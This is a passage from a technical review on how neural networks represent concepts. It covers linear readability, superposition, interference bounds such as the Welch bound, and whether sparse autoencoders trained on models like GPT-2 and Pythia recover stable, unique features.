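Uselis and colleagues then examined pretrained vision models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. The comparison with the untrained encoder makes this result more convincing than a low cosine alone. Models with more additive representations also did better on unseen combinations, but we can't tell from this correlation which caused the other.

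Generalisation could supply part of the missing inductive bias. If training favours representations that generalise in this demanding sense, it favours the clean code over the slanted one but not over the rotated one, so single coordinates could still mix concepts.

The argument also takes the list of concepts as given. In the grey disc example, a model could represent the two rival factors at right angles and generalise perfectly to new combinations of them. Something else, such as captions, would be needed to favour radius and brightness.

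The theorem also does not explain why training would produce a model that generalises. It assumes a fixed encoder and retrains only the probes, whereas in practice the encoder itself learns from one dataset. Language models meet new combinations throughout training, which may push them somewhat towards generalising, but the theorem does not cover that process. Uselis and colleagues suggest that models may converge on this geometry as they scale, a prediction that their theorem does not establish.

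### One three or several?

Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether 46 vision encoders represent the change from two to three in the same way in images of handwritten digits, raised fingers and spheres. They also tested nine other changes, such as clean to dirty and young to old.

Real photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one concept, so the team matched images of twos with images of threes to minimise the total distance between their representations. They then measured the cosine between each pair's displacement and the average displacement of the other pairs.

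Within one kind of image, the displacements agreed better than a random baseline in 99.1% of tests. This baseline is easy to beat, because a difference between the average two and the average three is enough to produce some agreement. Directions taken from one kind of image and tested on another beat the baseline in only 52.2% of tests. The figure was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse but 18.3% for dry to wet.

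For the change from two to three, an encoder trained with class labels showed no detectable agreement between kinds of image in 8 of the 12 comparisons. A CLIP model, trained to match images with captions, showed some agreement in all 12. This fits the idea that captions help by using the same word for things that look different. But the displacements in one kind of image had an average cosine of only 0.08 to 0.29 with the direction taken from another kind, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a single kind.

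Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, and their probes transferred better. But the encoders differed in training method, data and architecture as well as size, so the trend can't be attributed to scale.

Many of these encoders therefore have a readable "three" for digits and another for fingers, but no single factor for number. Linear readability does not show that a model has separated its concepts. If probes become more accurate as models grow, the concepts have become easier to read, but they may overlap as much as before. Even the gain in readability needs a baseline, because a linear probe with an offset, applied to a representation of width m, can fit any yes-or-no labelling of m + 1 inputs in general position. At a width of 5,120, that is 5,121 sentences.

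## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Tense and sentiment fit into a width of 2, and the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested take up little of a width of 4,096. But a language model has to represent far more properties than it has dimensions. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 but a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles. Researchers call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition.

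Superposition suggests that larger models might separate concepts better because they have more dimensions. But extra dimensions automatically lower some measures of overlap, and a larger model may also use them to represent more features.

### Two features in one coordinate

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Suppose one feature is 1 if a text mentions chess and 0 otherwise, and another is defined the same way for soup. The features are independent, and each is 1 with probability p. A model of width 1 can store both as a single number, chess minus soup. To read the chess feature, we apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. To read the soup feature, we flip the sign first. Both readings are correct unless a text mentions both chess and soup, in which case the stored value is 0 and the model detects neither.

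If p is 5%, both features appear together in 0.25% of texts, and sharing the coordinate gives an expected squared error of 0.005 over the two features. Storing only chess and always guessing the average for soup gives an error of 0.0475, almost ten times as large. If p is 50%, sharing gives an error of 0.5, while dropping soup gives only 0.25. The two errors are equal when p is one third.

The ReLU is essential. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

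### Elhage's toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network on the same problem with more features. Each of its n features is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, which has one column wᵢ of length m for each feature, compresses the features x into a vector h. The network then tries to recover them:

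h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where b contains a learned offset for each feature. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on how sparse the features were. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

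Storing a feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds interference, because reading one feature also picks up any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Without the ReLU, storing more than m features is never worthwhile. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error when only one feature is active, and a negative offset can cancel small positive interference. In the pentagon, each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so when one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings and an offset of about −0.31 removes the positive ones. The offset also weakens the active feature's reading, but slightly longer vectors can compensate.

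These corrections work less well when several features are active, because their interference adds up. With five features at 80% sparsity, 26% of inputs have two or more active. At 90% sparsity, only 8% do. Sparsity makes overlap worthwhile because the features that overlap seldom occur together.

### Overlap that no change of basis removes

Superposition is different from coordinate mixing. The rotated code for tense and sentiment mixes its coordinates even though its feature directions do not overlap, so a neuron that responds to several features does not by itself show superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments in which the random starting point of training led neurons to respond to several features, even though the network had a dimension available for each feature.

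An invertible linear map can remove the overlap in the slanted code, which has only two directions in two dimensions. But no invertible linear map or change of inner product can make more than m directions in m dimensions all perpendicular to one another. So if the last layer stores more features than it has dimensions, some of them must overlap in every equivalent model.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

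In m dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√m in size, which is 0.031 at a width of 1,024, 0.016 at 4,096 and 0.008 at 16,384. If both directions are vectors of length 1 and the first axis lies along the fixed one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/m.

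Careful arrangement can improve on random directions, but not by much on average. The Welch bound states that among n directions in m dimensions, where n is greater than m, the largest cosine (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, this gives 0.5, and directions 120 degrees apart achieve it. The proof uses the n × n table of cosines between the directions:

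1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to n.
2. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. This total is also the sum of all the squared cosines in the table.
3. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others shows that the average squared cosine is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest must be at least as big as the average.

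When n is much larger than m, the bound on the average is very close to 1/m. Random directions come close to this bound, so no training method can make the average overlap among all the features much lower than it would be for random directions.

Even random directions overlap less as width grows, so we compare models by their overlap relative to chance, which is the average squared cosine multiplied by the width m. Suppose the average squared cosine among ten concepts is 0.004 in a model of width 1,024 and 0.002 in one of width 4,096. Overlap relative to chance has doubled, from about 4 to about 8, even though the raw overlap has halved.

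This ratio can be well below 1 for all the stored features together only if there are few features per dimension. With twice as many features as dimensions, for example, it is at least about 0.5. But it can be zero for a short list of named concepts, because the model can give those concepts perpendicular directions and pack the other features more closely. A low ratio for such a list is therefore evidence about those concepts only.

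### Noise in the readout

To see how much a given overlap matters, suppose the representation is a sum of feature directions of length 1, and we read feature i by taking the inner product with its direction. If its own strength is zᵢ, the result is

zᵢ + Σ zⱼ cos(i, j),

where the sum runs over the other active features. If k other features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random, each term in the sum has an average of zero and an average square of 1/m. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variances add up to k/m. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, use a more general formula, which multiplies k by the average squared strength of an active feature and by the Welch bound on the average squared cosine.

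The table compares three widths, first with 64 other active features and then with a number proportional to width. The Welch bound and the largest random cosine are for a model that stores 100,000 features.

| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 | Width 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine between random directions | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Welch bound on the largest cosine | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
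| Largest cosine among random directions | about 0.20 | about 0.10 | about 0.05 |
| Noise variance with k = 64 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Typical noise with k = 64 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| k if it grows in proportion to width | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Typical noise with the growing k | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These differences greatly affect the number of false detections. Suppose a feature counts as present when its reading is above 0.5. With 64 active features and a width of 1,024, noise alone exceeds 0.5 for about 2.3% of absent features, or about 2,300 false detections per input. At a width of 4,096 there are about three, and at 16,384 there are almost never any. But if the number of active features, k, grows in proportion to width, the noise is the same at all three widths. The widest model then still has about 2,300 false detections per input, even though its typical cosine is only a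 quarter of the narrowest model's.

The variance that a linear probe explains also depends on the model's width. Shi and colleagues show that if n features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear readout from m dimensions can explain at most m/n of their variance on average. With 100,000 features, this limit is about 1% at a width of 1,024, 4% at 4,096 and 16% at 16,384. A probe's score could therefore rise sixteenfold with width even if the model stores the same features. A low score also doesn't show that a feature is absent, because a threshold can often detect a rare feature even when a linear readout explains little of its variance.

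### Superposition and scaling laws

A language model's loss, which measures its prediction error, falls in a regular way as the model grows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition is one reason. They trained a version of Elhage's toy model in which some features occur more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step. In some runs they reversed the decay, which pushed the length of each feature's vector towards 1.

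With strong weight decay, the model stored only the most frequent features, with little overlap, and ignored the rest. In this weak-superposition regime, the loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). If the frequencies follow a different pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

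With little or negative weight decay, the model stored every feature, and the feature directions overlapped. In this strong-superposition regime, most of the loss comes from interference, which depends on the squared cosines between those directions. The vectors of the more important features overlapped more evenly than random directions do, but their average squared cosine was still about 1/m. The loss therefore fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, and faster when a few features were much more common than the others.

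Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature and compared the token vectors in the output layer. All the vectors were nonzero, so by this definition the models were in the strong regime. The average squared cosine between them roughly followed 1/m, but the measurements were noisy and the team did not fit a line to them.

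They did fit the models' losses, using the formula

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where C and a are the same for all the models and L₀ depends on the model family and test dataset. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. With this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width.

The exponent is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it appears, because larger models are deeper as well as wider, and their parameter counts grow roughly as m^2.5. Any process that makes loss fall with parameter count in the usual way would also give an exponent near 0.9 when we plot loss against width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth probably contributes, and Shi and colleagues consider the mechanism not yet established.

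Superposition may also affect how fast models learn. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy model whose loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/time in the middle of training, whatever the feature frequencies. But we can't infer from a lower loss, whether from more width or more training, which concepts a model has separated.

### From tokens to concepts

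Token vectors in real models become closer to perpendicular as the models widen, but their measured overlaps match what we would expect from random directions.

Liu and colleagues call their treatment of tokens as features a "naive mapping". It helps with measurement because we know every token and its vector, whereas nobody has a complete list of a model's concepts. But there are several reasons to doubt that concepts behave like tokens.

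The average squared cosine over all pairs of tokens can hide strong overlap between related tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, most of them unrelated. If every token had a cosine of 0.5 with ten close relatives, this would add only 0.00005 to the average. At a width of m = 4,096, that is about a fifth of 1/m, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. This matters because the concepts we most often want to separate are closely related ones, such as biology and chemistry.

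Token vectors are also far from random in ways that matter for concepts. Park and colleagues found, for example, that the differences between the vectors of paired words are parallel. A model's token vectors can therefore overlap as much on average as random vectors do, while its concepts still have a great deal of structure.

Adding the same long vector to every token vector would push all the cosines towards 1 without changing any prediction. The 1/m trend suggests that training does not add a large shared vector of this kind, but the trend describes only the solutions that training finds, and only their output layer. The middle layers may be different.

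### More room or more features?

Extra width may not reduce interference, mainly because larger models may store more features. In Elhage's toy model, when there were many more equally important features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned. If each feature is active equally often, the number of active stored features, k, also doubles, so its ratio to the width, k/m, stays the same. The cosines between feature directions fall, but the readout is as noisy as before.

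This objection is hard to test under one of Elhage and colleagues' working definitions, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. That definition assumes that features separate in large enough models.

Guo and colleagues varied the width of the toy model, using 10,000 equally frequent features with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks gave some features vectors of substantial length and the rest vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored all of them. Beyond that point, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, where m is the width.

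The transition occurs because ignoring a feature adds the same error at any width, whereas storing it adds noise that decreases with width. With an average of E active features out of n, the critical width grows roughly as E log(n/E). In Guo's example, E log(n/E) is 265, so the critical width is roughly 265 times a moderate constant. As width increased, the number of stored features per dimension peaked near the transition. Extra width mainly lets the model store more features until the transition, after which it mainly reduces interference.

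We don't know which side of the transition language models are on, because nobody knows how many features language has. Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary size may be a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. Guo and colleagues also found that when some features are rarer than others, the critical width increases and the rarest features come last.

This last finding weakens the objection, because rare features add little to the noise. Suppose a larger model stores 10,000 extra features, each appearing in one text in 100,000. They raise the average number of active features per text by only 0.1. Frequent features also get more room in Guo's model, so common concepts such as tense might have less interference than average at every width. But if a larger model also activates many more features in each text, its readout may be no cleaner than a smaller model's.

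### How many features can linear probes read?

Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read all n of its features with a fixed maximum error whenever at most k are active. A width proportional to k² log n is enough, and a width proportional to (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. Nonlinear decoding is more complicated but can work with a width of only about k log(n/k).

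The required width depends only logarithmically on the number of stored features, n, but rises much faster with the number active at once, k. If k is fixed, doubling the width is enough to square n, for example from 100,000 to 10 billion. Doubling k while n stays fixed requires almost four times the width.

In the average noise calculation, a width proportional to k was enough because interference from different features partly cancels. Garg's guarantee must also cover the worst combination of features, in which all the interference has the same sign. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap must be below about ε/k. Random directions achieve this only when the width is proportional to k² log n/ε². Probes may therefore work well on ordinary text but fail on unusual combinations of concepts. Adding an offset and a ReLU after the probe, as the next layer of a network might, doesn't greatly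 increase the number of readable features.

Linear probes can read the slanted code even though its directions overlap, and they can still work when the overlap is much larger. Let c₁, c₂ and a be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose the model represents two features by c₁ + 3a and c₂ + 3a. The cosine between these directions is 0.9. A probe with weights c₁ still reads the first feature perfectly, because c₁ is perpendicular to both a and c₂. Similarly, a probe with weights c₂ reads the second. Garg and colleagues proved that a whole set of features can have nearly parallel directions and still be readable by linear probes. The probes for these features can also be nearly parallel to one another.

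The construction needs long vectors. If all the representation and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readout errors are small, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions. Real models don't generally limit vector lengths this way, so a high cosine between two concepts doesn't show that a probe will confuse them. The cosine may be high because all the features share a component. When there are many features, subtracting their average direction before measuring cosines would largely remove it.

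### Features that overlap usefully

The toy models discussed so far have independent features, so interference is noise. In real text, many concepts occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference between correlated features can help a model recover them.

In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, f. A model of width 1 can represent each of them with a weight of 0.71, so that the stored value is 0.71f + 0.71f = 1.41f. Multiplying this by 0.71 gives f, the correct reading for both. Half of each reading comes from the feature itself and half from interference. The cosine between the features is 1, the highest possible, but the model makes no errors on its training data. It fails on an input with only one of the features, because both readings are then half that feature's value.

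Prieto and colleagues tested a milder version of this effect on real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia and trained a network like Elhage's to compress and recover the list. Words that tend to appear together received similar directions, so "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". The months formed a circle, as Engels and colleagues had found in language models. The same circle appears in the word counts before any network has processed them, so it can arise from correlations in the data and does not necessarily show that the network understands the calendar.

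Sharing directions helps a network more when its width is small. In a test with 12 features whose correlations form a circle, networks of width less than 6 reproduced the circle. Networks of width 6 to 10 mostly arranged the features in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to filter out interference. At a width of 12, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the experiments on Wikipedia, words formed clear clusters by meaning at a width of 200 and weaker clusters at 800.

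The weakening clusters are a better reason than the 1/m trend to expect less overlap in larger models, because random directions don't cluster by meaning in the first place. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional map of the word vectors, and we can't tell from it how much the overlap fell relative to chance.

The clusters also returned when the team added weight decay to the wider network. Storing n features separately requires vectors whose squared lengths add up to about n, whereas sharing directions among correlated features can reduce the total to about m, which weight decay favours. Liu's independent features gain less from sharing directions, and for them weight decay led the network to drop features instead. A comparison of overlap across model sizes therefore needs to keep weight decay constant, or it may measure a change in training settings rather than an effect of width.

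## Whether sparse autoencoders recover a model's own features

The usual tool for finding the features of a model in superposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because these features can't be found by reading the model's coordinates one at a time. SAEs often produce features with clear meanings, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. But if several different lists of features describe the same activations equally well, the clear features may come from the SAE, and finding them wouldn't show that the model itself keeps these concepts apart.

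### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites the vector h from one layer of a model in two steps. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds an offset and sets most of the results to zero, which gives a list z of n strengths. The decoder then adds up n fixed directions in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = Dz + b,

where b is another offset. The columns of D are the dictionary. Each one is a direction of length 1, and there are usually many more of them than the width m. A popular version, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k largest strengths. For GPT-2, which has a width of 768, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 directions with k = 64.

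Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes many of them to zero, and α sets the size of the penalty. A TopK SAE doesn't need the second term because it already limits the number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither term measures whether the dictionary matches any particular set of underlying features.

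Different combinations of features can produce the same vector, and sparsity is the inductive bias that selects one of them. For instance, three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a plane add up to zero, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) describe the same vector. A preference for fewer active features selects the first.

The same preference can also select the wrong features. The clean code for tense and sentiment places the four example sentences at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A dictionary with directions for present, past, positive and negative uses two active features per sentence. Another dictionary of the same size has one direction for each combination, such as "present and positive", and needs only one. Both reconstruct the vectors perfectly, but the feature strengths for each sentence add up to 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second. An SAE would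 therefore favour four features that each blend tense with sentiment, although the model keeps the two concepts in separate coordinates.

### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that we know the dictionary and only want to find the strengths. Let μ be the largest cosine between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate a theorem from 2005 by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov: no vector has two different codes with at most k active features each if

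k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

A short argument shows why:

1. If two such codes gave the same vector, their difference s would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and Ds would be zero.
2. Let sᵢ be the largest entry of s, ignoring signs. The inner product of Ds with direction i is sᵢ plus at most 2k − 1 other terms, each no larger than μ|sᵢ|.
3. These terms can cancel sᵢ only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition rules out.

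By the Welch bound, μ can't be much below 1/64 for a large dictionary at width 4,096, and even at 1/64 the theorem allows at most 32 active features. At width 768, the best possible limit is about 14, far below the 64 that Gerasimov and colleagues used. If μ is 0.10, about the largest cosine expected among 100,000 random directions at width 4,096, the limit falls to 5.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a random dictionary, any m directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so exact codes with up to m/2 active features are unique. But with that many active features, a small error in the vector could produce a very different code.

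### When the dictionary is unknown too

An SAE must learn its dictionary from the same vectors it describes. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011; journal version 2015) gave conditions under which the data determine both the dictionary and the codes, up to natural symmetries such as the order of the features. When the conditions hold, any learning method that respects the sparsity limit and reconstructs the data recovers the original features. The data must be sparse combinations of fixed directions, and there must be enough samples.

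In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) write that earlier uniqueness theorems of this kind compare only dictionaries with the correct number of directions and the correct limit on active features. Their own result relaxes this requirement. A dictionary is "well-behaved" if no small group of its directions comes close to cancelling out. If a true dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K active features, then no other well-behaved dictionary can do so with fewer active features, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

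The theorem also assumes that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. The tense and sentiment example violates this because every strength is 1. If the sentences also varied in how positive they were, a single "present and positive" direction could no longer describe all of them. Many concepts in text have strengths that are closer to fixed than freely varying, and many combinations of concepts never occur.

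Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), a TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166 on activations of length 1. So experiments are needed to determine whether SAEs find the same features each time they are trained.

### Same data, different seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order, at one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features, and only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features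 were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

These figures are still far above chance. At this width, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so a direction halfway between tense and sentiment would count as a match for either.

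A feature can be easy to interpret even if it depends on the seed. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had a match in about 75% of the others. Their dictionaries were half the size of those for Pythia, and they compared only the dictionary directions, so the two results are not directly comparable. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's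 predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features.

The unstable features seem to be different choices of direction within the same subspace of activation space. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well in another, and the subspace they spanned in one run approximated the subspace in other runs well. As with rotated Gaussian factors, the data seem to determine the subspace but not the axes within it. However, the subspace takes up about 60% of GPT-2's dimensions, by a measure of how evenly the directions fill the space. A random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector.

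### Splitting and absorption

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAE features are not canonical units, because they depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary may split a broad feature from a smaller one into several narrower features, rather than simply adding new ones. Miller and colleagues note that Leask's team also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, and that it could rebuild them from a smaller set of features.

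The sparsity penalty also causes a related problem called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents the token "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for "lion". An accurate dictionary needs two active features for this token, but a dictionary that replaces the "lion" direction with the sum of the two needs only one. The "starts with L" feature then does not activate on "lion", even though the information is present in the model's activations. The learned directions for "lion" and "starts with L" also have a cosine of 0.71, so an SAE can create directional overlap that does not exist in the model.

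Peng and colleagues observed splitting and absorption in a text-embedding model from Google, which turns a text into one vector. In a dictionary of 512 directions, a feature for the initial letter "a" was active on at least 88% of the examples in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest feature was active on only 24% of the "ab" examples, because a separate "ab" feature had taken over. In a dictionary of 131,072, the broad feature was active on at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrower ones.

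The return of the broad feature suggests that splitting is partly caused by a shortage of capacity. The dip disappeared when the team allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. Much of the splitting may therefore come from setting k, the number of active features, too low. Setting k too high can also cause errors. In a synthetic experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the known features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

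### Features from untrained networks

If clean features are evidence of what a model has learned, an untrained model should not produce them. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and scored automatic explanations of the resulting features. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in several settings, the average scores were similar to those for trained models. This is not very surprising, because even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find features for particular words.

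Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE itself. The first baseline tests whether a score depends on what the model has learned, and theirs tests whether it depends on what the SAE has learned. A high interpretability score without either baseline is weak evidence that the model separates its concepts.

### Making dictionaries agree

Recent work has made SAEs more consistent, usually by changing how they compute feature strengths or arrange feature directions. Nelson and colleagues first proved that a stable dictionary does not guarantee a unique sparse code. Two directions in the dictionary can span the same plane as two others, so the same activation may have several equally sparse codes.

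They then proved that two SAEs must nearly agree, up to the order and sign of their features, under four conditions. Both must reconstruct the data well. For any two inputs, the feature directions active in either one must all be nearly perpendicular to each other. Features must also occur in varied enough combinations and at varied enough strengths. As the reconstruction error approaches zero, so does the remaining disagreement.

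To meet these conditions, the team allowed negative strengths, then penalized overlap between directions likely to be active together, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output five times. The table shows the results for Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 4,096 directions and k = 40. The last column gives the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

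| Version | Squared error | Average cosine between matched directions | Agreement on active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Overlap penalty also added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Five-step encoder also added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

The most consistent version has a slightly higher error than TopK, and the version with the lowest error is slightly less consistent by both measures. The first two changes add almost no training time, while the five-step encoder lengthens training from about four hours to five. On synthetic data made of sparse sums of random directions, different runs of the final version agreed almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement on real activations to the optimiser, but another possible cause is that those activations are not sparse sums.

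*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder. For every input, the method solves a separate optimisation problem to find the best strengths, and then it updates the dictionary. It was tested on two vision models and two language models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. The average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, and the average correlation between matched strengths was 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six existing methods, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best existing method on each measure, so most of the improvement is in the strengths.

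The method needs extra computation for every input, and all four models had a width of only 768. A high consistency score can also be misleading. Without a penalty on similar directions, the method scored higher on Pythia-160M (a cosine of 0.84 instead of 0.81), but the dictionary contained 3,191 duplicates.

In synthetic tests, SAEs that agreed more with each other also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the strengths. This is good evidence that consistency is worth measuring, but it doesn't show how fine-grained the features should be. For one vision model, a "Golden Retriever" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to six features in the largest, for properties such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. Separate runs may agree at each dictionary size while the list of concepts still depends on that size.

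Peng and colleagues proved that even a dictionary with too few directions recovers the most common true features, provided that it uses the right number of active features and comes close to the lowest possible error. Larger dictionaries should then keep those features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², a dictionary of 131,072 directions is sure to recover only about 360c features, where c is an unknown constant.

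The experiments were more encouraging. In two large embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a 4,096-direction dictionary had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the axes of greatest variation, mostly produced almost no shared directions. The method requires no change to the SAE, but it needs large dictionaries and a good choice of k, and nobody knows the right k for a real model. The main tests also vary the dictionary size and the data rather than the random seed.

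For concepts in a hierarchy, the theory guarantees less. If "lion" always implies "animal", we can subtract any multiple of the "animal" direction from the "lion" direction and make up the difference by raising the strength of "animal" whenever "lion" is active. Each feature is still active on the same inputs as before. The data can therefore determine when each feature is active without determining the angle between their directions.

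Miller and colleagues changed the model as well as the dictionary. They took an existing SAE with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, a model of width 2,304, and trained it further on mathematics problems with a penalty on overlapping directions. They then inserted the SAE into the middle of the model, froze the dictionary and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it. When they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the mathematics problems did not change significantly.

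The two training stages took about 8 and 16 hours on four large graphics processors. The measured gain is in the precision of edits, not in agreement between seeds. With at most 20 active features, the uniqueness theorem requires every pair of directions to have a cosine below 1/39, but the penalty lowers only the average overlap. We also can't learn which features a model had originally from a version fine-tuned to fit a dictionary.

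### Comparing dictionaries across model sizes

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% on Pythia-160M. The dictionary for Llama had 131,000 directions, four times as many as the one for Pythia. On Pythia alone, larger dictionaries and larger values of k both reduced agreement, while longer training increased it. The difference between the two models may therefore have nothing to do with their size.

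Using the same dictionary size for every model doesn't remove the problem. A dictionary of 32,768 directions has 256 directions per dimension for the smallest Pythia model, whose width is 128, but only 6.4 for the largest, whose width is 5,120. If we instead use 32 directions per dimension for every model, the dictionary grows from 4,096 to 163,840 directions, and the larger model may get more specific features for that reason alone. Using the same k for every model has a similar drawback. If larger models activate more features on each token, the same k will cause more absorption in them and make their concepts appear more entangled.

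Peng and colleagues showed the size of these effects by measuring the cosines between 22 features for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" in the same Google model. The median cosine fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 directions to 0.008 in one of 131,072, which also allowed twice as many active features. If a study had found the first value in a small model and the second in a large one, the drop would look like strong evidence that entanglement falls with scale.

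To compare the models convincingly, we would train many dictionaries on each one, varying their size, k, amount of training and seed, and repeat this on copies of the models with random weights. If the features that recur across seeds overlapped less in the larger model at every setting, and the difference was bigger than the one between the untrained copies, that would be evidence that the larger model's activations have a cleaner sparse description. This evidence would apply only to the part of the activations that the dictionaries reconstruct, so we would also need to know whether they leave more of the larger model's activations unexplained.

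## Scoring disentanglement by correlation and prediction

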